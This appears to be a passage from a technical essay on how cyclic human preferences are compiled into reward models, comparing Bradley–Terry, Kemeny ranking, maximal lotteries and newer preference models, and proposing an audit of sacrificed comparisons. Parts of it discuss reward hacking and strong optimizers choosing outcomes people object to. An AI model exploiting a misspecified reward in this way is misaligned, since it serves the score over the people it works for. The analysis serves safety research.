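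In the ten-option spectrum, the objection to the system's choice can't exceed strength 3. It could grow without limit only if the spectrum continued indefinitely and the person's objection to the far end kept getting stronger. Bradley–Terry would not prevent this, because even an unlimited objection won't change the system's choice if the long comparison is rare enough. But log odds measure how reliably a person chooses, so even unlimited strength wouldn't by itself show that the harm was unlimited.

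Strong optimization can also lead to catastrophe when the possible loss is limited. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold. This threshold can be no higher than the best a system could do without any information about the world or the person's wishes. They prove that a highly capable system optimizing a fixed reward over outcomes will fall below the threshold unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what the person wants.

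Identifying one safe outcome isn't enough, because the system may be unable to bring it about. The reward also has to identify alternatives, and possibly alternatives to those. The required information grows as the chance of achieving any particular outcome shrinks. For a coding system, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that a safe plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, or nothing outside a group of similar ones, but human preferences are probably more predictable than that.

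### Measuring loss without a true utility

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified when it does not preserve the true reward's ordering, and measures the gap as the difference between the two rewards. A developer can in principle use this measure when a cycle comes from noise around a consistent ranking. But if the cycle is real, no true reward reproduces the person's preferences, so the gap cannot be calculated and the rise and fall in the gold score has no direct equivalent.

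A developer can still count overrides, as in the last column of the best-of-n table. In each override, the system picked one option even though the person prefers another that was available. But a simple count treats weak and strong preferences alike, and it can't be zero when every option in the cycle is available.

Another measure is the strength of the strongest recorded preference against each option, which is 3 for A9 and 1 for every other option. Some objection is unavoidable, but picking A9 makes the strongest one greater than necessary by 2. In the three-option example with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the strongest objections are 1 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so this measure favours A.

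This measure includes only comparisons that someone has made. The objection to A8 appears weak, with a strength of 1, but the person has never compared A8 with A0. If A8 is almost as bad as A9, they may object to it almost as strongly. A developer who uses this measure should therefore ask the person to compare the option the system is likely to pick with other options, especially those far from it.

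A developer who tests each new version of a system only against the previous one can miss the loss entirely. Suppose successive versions produce A0 through A9, and the person prefers each output to the one before it 73% of the time. The developer records nine improvements in a row, but when A0 and A9 are compared directly, the person prefers A0 95% of the time. Testing each new version against the original as well would reveal this.

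The same problem affects one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies. They prove that a person can keep gaining true utility by regularly updating the proxy to cover the attributes they currently care about most, provided the system changes the world slowly relative to the updates and doesn't waste resources. With a true utility, small improvements add up to a large one. In the spectrum, the person would approve all nine steps from A0 to A9 but then want to return to A0.

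### Would uncertainty about the objective help?

Armstrong questions whether strong optimization of an imperfect objective is always a mistake. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), he imagines a robot that gives a 50.1% probability to a reward for standing on the left square and 49.9% to a reward for standing on the right. Its best policy is to go left and stay there, which earns nothing under the second reward even though that reward is almost as likely. But before it is settled which reward will be more likely, a policy of staying on the more likely one's square has a higher expected return under either reward than moving back and forth, because the robot earns nothing on the square in between.

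*All I know is Goodhart* makes a related argument about a factory that produces metal pieces, only some of which are usable nails. A system that maximizes metal pieces does badly if the true goal is usable nails, but very well if the true goal is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of usable nails. The average of these two goals is the number of metal pieces. People expect maximizing metal pieces to fail because they know that the second goal is implausible. Armstrong concludes that fears of such failures contain information about human values, which a designer should put into the objective.

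Most good things have diminishing returns. If each extra turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, the robot's best policy is to keep returning to both squares. Armstrong thinks designers needn't worry too much about Goodhart's law if they average over the possible rewards, put them on a common scale, account for diminishing returns, and include the ideal reward among the candidates without giving it an unfairly low probability.

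A real cycle fails the last condition, because no reward function represents the person's preferences. Averaging over several imperfect candidates can reverse comparisons that nearly all of them preserve. Suppose each of the nine tied rankings of the spectrum gives 9 points to its first-place option, 8 to its second, and so on. A0 then averages 5 points, A1 averages 4.9, and the averages continue to fall until A9, which averages 4. The average reverses all nine steps, although each ranking keeps eight of them.

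Diminishing returns are more useful when the system makes many choices. An assistant that orders lunch for Fred, who has cyclic preferences in Baumann's example, could rotate between the three dishes, and Fred might enjoy the variety. Rotation doesn't help with a choice that can only be made once.

In *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, Armstrong argues that keeping people's inconsistent preferences needn't do much harm. He compares them to a one-off price control on bread, which leads bakers to make smaller loaves and more cake but does little damage to the economy. Similarly, a powerful AI would find ways to satisfy an inconsistent preference with few resources. For example, it could reassure people who fear terrorism with visible security measures while putting most of its effort into preventing more common causes of death. Armstrong calls the analogy weak and says it needs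 more investigation.

The analogy suggests keeping the odd comparison in the objective, but it doesn't show that the system will act on the reason behind it. A commenter worried that an AI could find ways around real preferences as easily as it gets around biases. In the spectrum, for example, one of Kemeny's nine tied rankings runs from A8 down to A0, with A9 last. This ranking keeps the preference for A0 over A9, but a strong optimizer following it will pick A8. If the person objected to torture, and A8 contains slightly milder torture than A9, the system will still choose an outcome with torture in it.

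### Limiting the search

A developer can also limit how hard the system optimizes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any limit on how much information the reward contains, some reward within that limit, optimized by some amount, does better than no information. They assume only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, doesn't guarantee that every imperfect reward has an amount of optimization that helps, or that a developer can find it.

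Aouad and colleagues prove that if true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a system that moves K nats from the original model can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K). Reversing the signs in the proof shows that the system can't lower the average by more than that either. With K = 0.5, the limit in each direction is one standard deviation.

Unlike this limit, a limit on how often the system picks a particular option doesn't depend on a true reward. Suppose the original system picks each of the ten options equally often. If the developer allows it to move at most 0.5 nats from there, it can pick A9 at most slightly less than half the time, however high A9 scores. If the original system picked A9 one time in a million, the same 0.5-nat allowance would keep it to about 5%.

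Limiting the search also gives up some of its benefits, so the developer has to decide where to stop. In the example with three outputs, true acceptability peaks at four draws, so that is the best place to stop. The spectrum has no such peak, so the developer has to decide how often to let the system pick A9 over A0. The scores can't settle this, because they already rank A9 first.

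## Checking what was lost and when to keep the cycle

A developer who has compiled a cycle into one score can still find out what it cost, provided the original comparisons are on file. An audit could go like this:

1. List every comparison that the score reverses or ties, with its strength and the person's reason for it.
2. Check whether the cyclic part is larger than noise alone would produce.
3. Compile the comparisons again with other rules, orders of arrival and sampling weights.
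4. Record whether the top option changes.
5. Show the sacrificed comparisons to the people who made them.

### Listing the sacrificed comparisons

The developer has to check the final score against every original choice. A list of deleted comparisons is not enough, because scoring by wins minus losses can also reverse comparisons that the developer kept.

The reasons behind preferences matter because reversing one preference can remove a consideration entirely. For Fred, the diner in Baumann's example, the order saltimbocca, spaghetti, pizza reverses only his preference for pizza over saltimbocca. But that is the only one of his three preferences based on price, so a system following this order will always recommend the most expensive dish.

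The strength of a preference is hard to measure when a person almost always makes the same choice. If a person's true strength for A over B is 4 in log odds, they have a 70% chance of picking A in all of 20 trials, which would make the estimated strength infinite. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) explains why such errors matter. Suppose people pick X over Y 99% of the time and Y over Z 2% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that they pick X over Z 67% of the time. If they really pick X over Y 97% of the time, the prediction drops to 40%, which reverses the order of X and Z.

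In the three-option example, the choice probabilities add up to 0.59 more than Regenwetter and colleagues' limit for transitive preferences. With 20 answers per pair, the standard error of the total is about 0.13, so noise is unlikely to explain the excess. For larger datasets, the developer can simulate votes from the fitted scores, as Xing did, and compare the cyclic parts of the simulated and real votes.

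### Compiling the comparisons again

The table applies the audit to the three-option example, using results from earlier sections. The ratios show how often the developer asks about A–B, B–C and C–A.

| Method | Order | Sacrificed comparisons (strength) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest reversals | Three-way tie | Any one of the three |
| Kemeny's rule or ranked pairs | A, B, C | C over A (1) |
| Order of arrival, A over B last | B, C, A | A over B (4) |
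| Least squares, 1 : 1 : 1 | A, C, B | B over C (2), C over A (1) |
| Least squares, 1 : 1 : 10 | C, A, B | B over C (2) |
| Least squares, 0.1 : 1 : 1 | B, C, A | A over B (4) |
| Bradley–Terry, 1 : 1 : 1 | A, B, C | C over A (1) |
| Bradley–Terry, 1 : 4 : 1 | B, A, C | A over B (4), C over A (1) |
| Bradley–Terry, 1 : 1 : 10 | C, B, A | A over B (4), B over C (2) |
| Majority labels | All level | All three, as ties |
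| Armstrong's energy formula | A, then B and C level | C over A (1), B over C (2, as a tie) |

Each option comes first in some rows, and no comparison survives in all of them. B or C comes first only if the method ignores preference strengths or the pairs are sampled unevenly. A comes first under every method that uses preference strengths and weights each pair equally, so a developer who can justify equal weights has a fairly good case for A.

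Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, test rankings by estimating how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, removing the most influential votes and fitting the scores again. This method may miss some weaknesses, but any change it finds is real, because the final step recomputes the scores exactly. Removing 0.003% of the votes, which would be one or two votes in a set of 50,000, was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, were more stable.

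A ranking can fail this test even when the preferences contain no cycle, because a few votes can decide between two nearly equal models. It can also pass the test and still depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose the person in the three-option example makes 100 choices per pair, and the developer picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. The developer would have to remove 31 of the 300 choices to move A out of first place. But if the developer asks about C and A twice as often, C comes first, even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

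### Why a low average loss can hide an important reversal

Average loss gives little weight to rare pairs. Suppose a person prefers one option with strength 4, but the fitted score puts the other option ahead by 1. This error adds about 1.7 bits of loss each time the pair appears. If the pair makes up one comparison in 1,000, it raises the average loss by only 0.0017 bits, half the loss Xing measured on Chatbot Arena.

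A system that searches hard will almost always choose the wrongly favoured option if it has the highest score. The audit should therefore sort the reversals by strength and mark those involving options the system is likely to pick.

### What to do when the top option changes

Showing people the comparisons that were lost may resolve the cycle, if they withdraw those preferences. If the person in the three-option example stands by all three preferences and the top option still depends on the method, the developer has a reason to keep the cycle.

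The system can then show the person A, B and C together when a decision comes up and ask them to choose. Their answer is new information because they have so far judged only pairs, and they can give it without withdrawing any earlier preference. This is practical for a few important decisions but not for every sentence a language model writes. As a compromise, the system could ask only when every available option faces a strong objection. The strongest objection to A has strength 1, so a system that asks only when every option faces an objection stronger than 2 would choose A without asking.

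Deferring the decision gives the person more time, but it can be worse than any of the options, as when Fred goes without lunch. The developer can measure how bad deferring is by including "do nothing" among the options people compare.

As with idealized reflections, a cautious system could act only where all the compilations agree. The rows of the audit table don't agree on the order of any two of A, B and C, so this system would have no instruction about them. If the developer includes only methods that use the strengths and weight the pairs equally, all the methods agree on A. Because the choice of methods can decide the answer, the developer should make it before seeing their results.

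*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter form of agreement. A robust Condorcet winner is an option that doesn't lose to any other under any plausible weighting of the user groups. None of the three options in the example qualifies, because each loses to another.

### Choosing at random

Some methods choose among the options at random instead of ranking them. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other option, or mixture of options, beats it on average. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn. Researchers later rediscovered it under other names, including the von Neumann winner.

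The method starts with a margin for each pair, which is positive for the preferred option and negative for the other. A lottery p is maximal if

average margin of p over q ≥ 0, for every lottery q

where the average is over one random draw from p and one from q. John von Neumann's theorem on two-player games guarantees that such a lottery always exists. A computer can find one efficiently even with many options, unlike the best ranking under Kemeny's rule.

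If we use the strengths as margins, the three-option example gives A a probability of 2/7, B 1/7 and C 4/7. The table compares each option with this mixture.

| Option | Against A (2/7) | Against B (1/7) | Against C (4/7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +4 | −1 | (4 − 4)/7 = 0 |
| B | −4 | 0 | +2 | (−8 + 8)/7 = 0 |
| C | +1 | −2 | 0 | (2 − 2)/7 = 0 |

Every option ties with the mixture, so none beats it, and neither does any combination of them.

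In a three-way cycle, the lottery picks each option with probability proportional to the strength of the comparison between the other two. C is the most likely choice because A beats B so heavily. Only C beats A, and only by 1, so the lottery must pick C often to avoid losing to A on average. None of the methods with equal weights put C first.

The result also depends on how the developer measures the margins. The usual margin is the probability of choosing one option minus the probability of choosing the other. Here the margins are 0.96, 0.76 and 0.46, which give A 35%, B 21% and C 44%. If only the direction of each preference counts, each option gets a third.

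But like Armstrong's formula, a maximal lottery doesn't give a pair more influence when people are asked about it more often. In the ten-option spectrum from the previous section, the lottery never picks A9 if the data include its comparison with A0, however rarely, and show the preference for A0.

Pairs that nobody has compared are still a problem. Khalaf and colleagues count them as ties. In the spectrum, every maximal lottery then picks A8 at least a fifth of the time, because the data contain no direct comparison in which A0 beats A8. If A8 is nearly as bad as A9, the lottery gives little protection.

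### Nash learning from human feedback

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that maximal lotteries are a good target for training language models. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea. Developers first train a preference model to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They then train a language model against versions of itself, rewarding responses likely to win.

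The goal is a policy, or way of choosing responses, that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π beats π′)

For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, this policy is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers also penalise the policy for moving too far from the original model.

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without this penalty, the solution mixes responses exactly when no response beats every other by majority. If it mixes responses and there are no ties, it uses at least three. A system that fully optimises a reward tends to settle on a single response. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* notes that Munos and colleagues also gave more diverse outputs as a reason for using their method.

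*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports another argument for maximal lotteries. If each annotator has a consistent utility function and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, maximal lotteries have nearly the smallest possible worst-case loss of average utility among methods that use only anonymous pairwise choices. This supports using them when a cycle comes from pooling different people's preferences. The argument doesn't apply when one person's preferences contain a real cycle.

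### What randomizing gives up

A lottery doesn't preserve all three preferences when the system has to act. If it draws A, the person would rather have C. If it draws B, they would rather have A, and if it draws C, they would rather have B. The average strength of these objections is

(2/7 × 1) + (1/7 × 4) + (4/7 × 2) = 2

Always choosing A leaves an objection of strength only 1. No alternative beats the lottery on average, but the lottery doesn't make the typical objection as weak as possible. Someone who faces the decision only once may reasonably care more about the option they get than about that average.

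Random choice has a clearer benefit when a cycle comes from several people. In Condorcet's example, it gives each annotator their favourite a third of the time, which treats them equally. When the cycle comes from one person, random choice may only give that person different answers to the same question.

The probabilities can also change suddenly. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three AI models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, while Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, which forms a cycle. Every margin is 0.6. If 49% of users speak English, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 almost 50% each. At 51%, model 1 beats both others, so the lottery always picks it.

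To reduce this sensitivity, they propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over a range of plausible group sizes. They tested the idea on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouped by prompt language. The ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. A robust lottery spread its choices across four models and did better in the language group where it performed worst, but slightly worse in the groups that the ordinary lottery served best. The developer also had to decide how large a change in group sizes to guard against.

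The LMArena result also shows that there is often no cycle at the top for a maximal lottery to resolve. The ordinary lottery gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro because no other model beat it in the pooled votes.

### The General Preference Model

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles, but reading every pair of responses is slow. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which reads each response once and gives it a list of numbers. With two numbers, x and y, the strength of response i over response j is

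xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

This is the formula that Liu, Chen and Yan used in their fast method for Kemeny's rule. It can reproduce the three-option example exactly:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0, 4)
- C = (−½, −1)

For instance, the strength of B over C is 0 × (−1) − 4 × (−½) = 2. Longer lists add more terms of the same kind, and a long enough list can reproduce any set of strengths. Zhang and colleagues usually scale each list so that the squares of its numbers sum to 1, which keeps training stable. Two numbers per response are then too few for this example, but four are enough.

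They tested the model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-written ratings. Each cycle has three responses to the same prompt, each of which beats another on a different criterion. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on another criterion. They made four datasets this way, with 216 to 363 instances each.

The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the test comparisons correctly in every dataset. A Bradley–Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Because it gives each response a single score, it can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, or 67%. Three of its four results are close to that limit, though Zhang and colleagues compare the results to random guessing. The experiment shows that the new model can learn cycles, but doesn't measure how common they are in human judgments.

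On RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary preference questions, the General Preference Model originally scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry 74.9%, both with a small base model. When *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the comparison with newly trained models, the scores were 81.0% and 79.8%. Most of the original gap therefore came from a weaker Bradley–Terry baseline.

### The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model

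*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* combines an ordinary reward with the General Preference Model. In the simplest version of this Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, the strength of i over j is

[r(i) − r(j)] + [xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ]

The reward r is meant to capture overall quality, and the second part cycles. This helps when one response beats every member of a cycle. With only two numbers per response, the General Preference Model can't represent this case, because the cycle's members have to point in directions all around a circle and a response can beat only those within half of it. The hybrid model can represent it by giving the best response a high reward.

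The researchers again built their cycles from UltraFeedback ratings, this time adding a fourth response that beat the other three. The hybrid model learned these preferences faster and more accurately than a General Preference Model with four numbers, but neither model's cycle tests used cycles that people had expressed.

Results on the broader benchmark RewardBench 2 were close:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best hybrid model |
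|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The paper emphasises the hybrid model's results on questions with several equally good answers. With the larger base model, the hybrid scored 74.51% on these questions, and the other two methods each scored 73.53%. These percentages match 76 and 75 correct answers out of 102, a difference of one question.

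A developer doing an audit also can't use the size of the hybrid model's second part as a direct measure of how cyclic people's preferences are. That part is purely cyclic only if its numbers average zero across responses, but in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51. The researchers accept that it may contain some ordinary ranking information.

They then used the preference models to train a language model over three rounds. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, training with the hybrid model produced a length-adjusted win rate of 43.0%, compared with 40.3% for the General Preference Model and 40.1% for Bradley–Terry. A training schedule that gave more weight to the reward raised the hybrid model's result to 44.8%. This schedule ignored the cyclic part in the first round and gave it only 42% of its normal weight in the third, so the improvement is not good evidence that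 respecting cycles made the responses better.

### When the system must choose one option

Both models can store the preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A unchanged. But a system that uses either model to choose one option still has to override the preference for the option that beats its choice.

Training can also turn the stored comparisons back into a single score for each response. Zhang and colleagues' training method scores a response by its average strength against other responses from the same language model. If the model produces A, B and C equally often, the scores are 1, −2/3 and −1/3, as in least squares, so the first round of training favours A. As A becomes more common, C's score rises because C beats A, and later rounds may favour C.

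Both papers prove that, under certain assumptions, the average of the policies from all rounds approaches a balanced mixture. But their experiments test each round's policy separately, and when preferences form a cycle, these policies can keep changing without settling on the mixture.

Keeping the cycle still has a practical advantage over storing only a score. When the system recommends A, it can tell the person that they usually prefer C to A and let them choose C instead.
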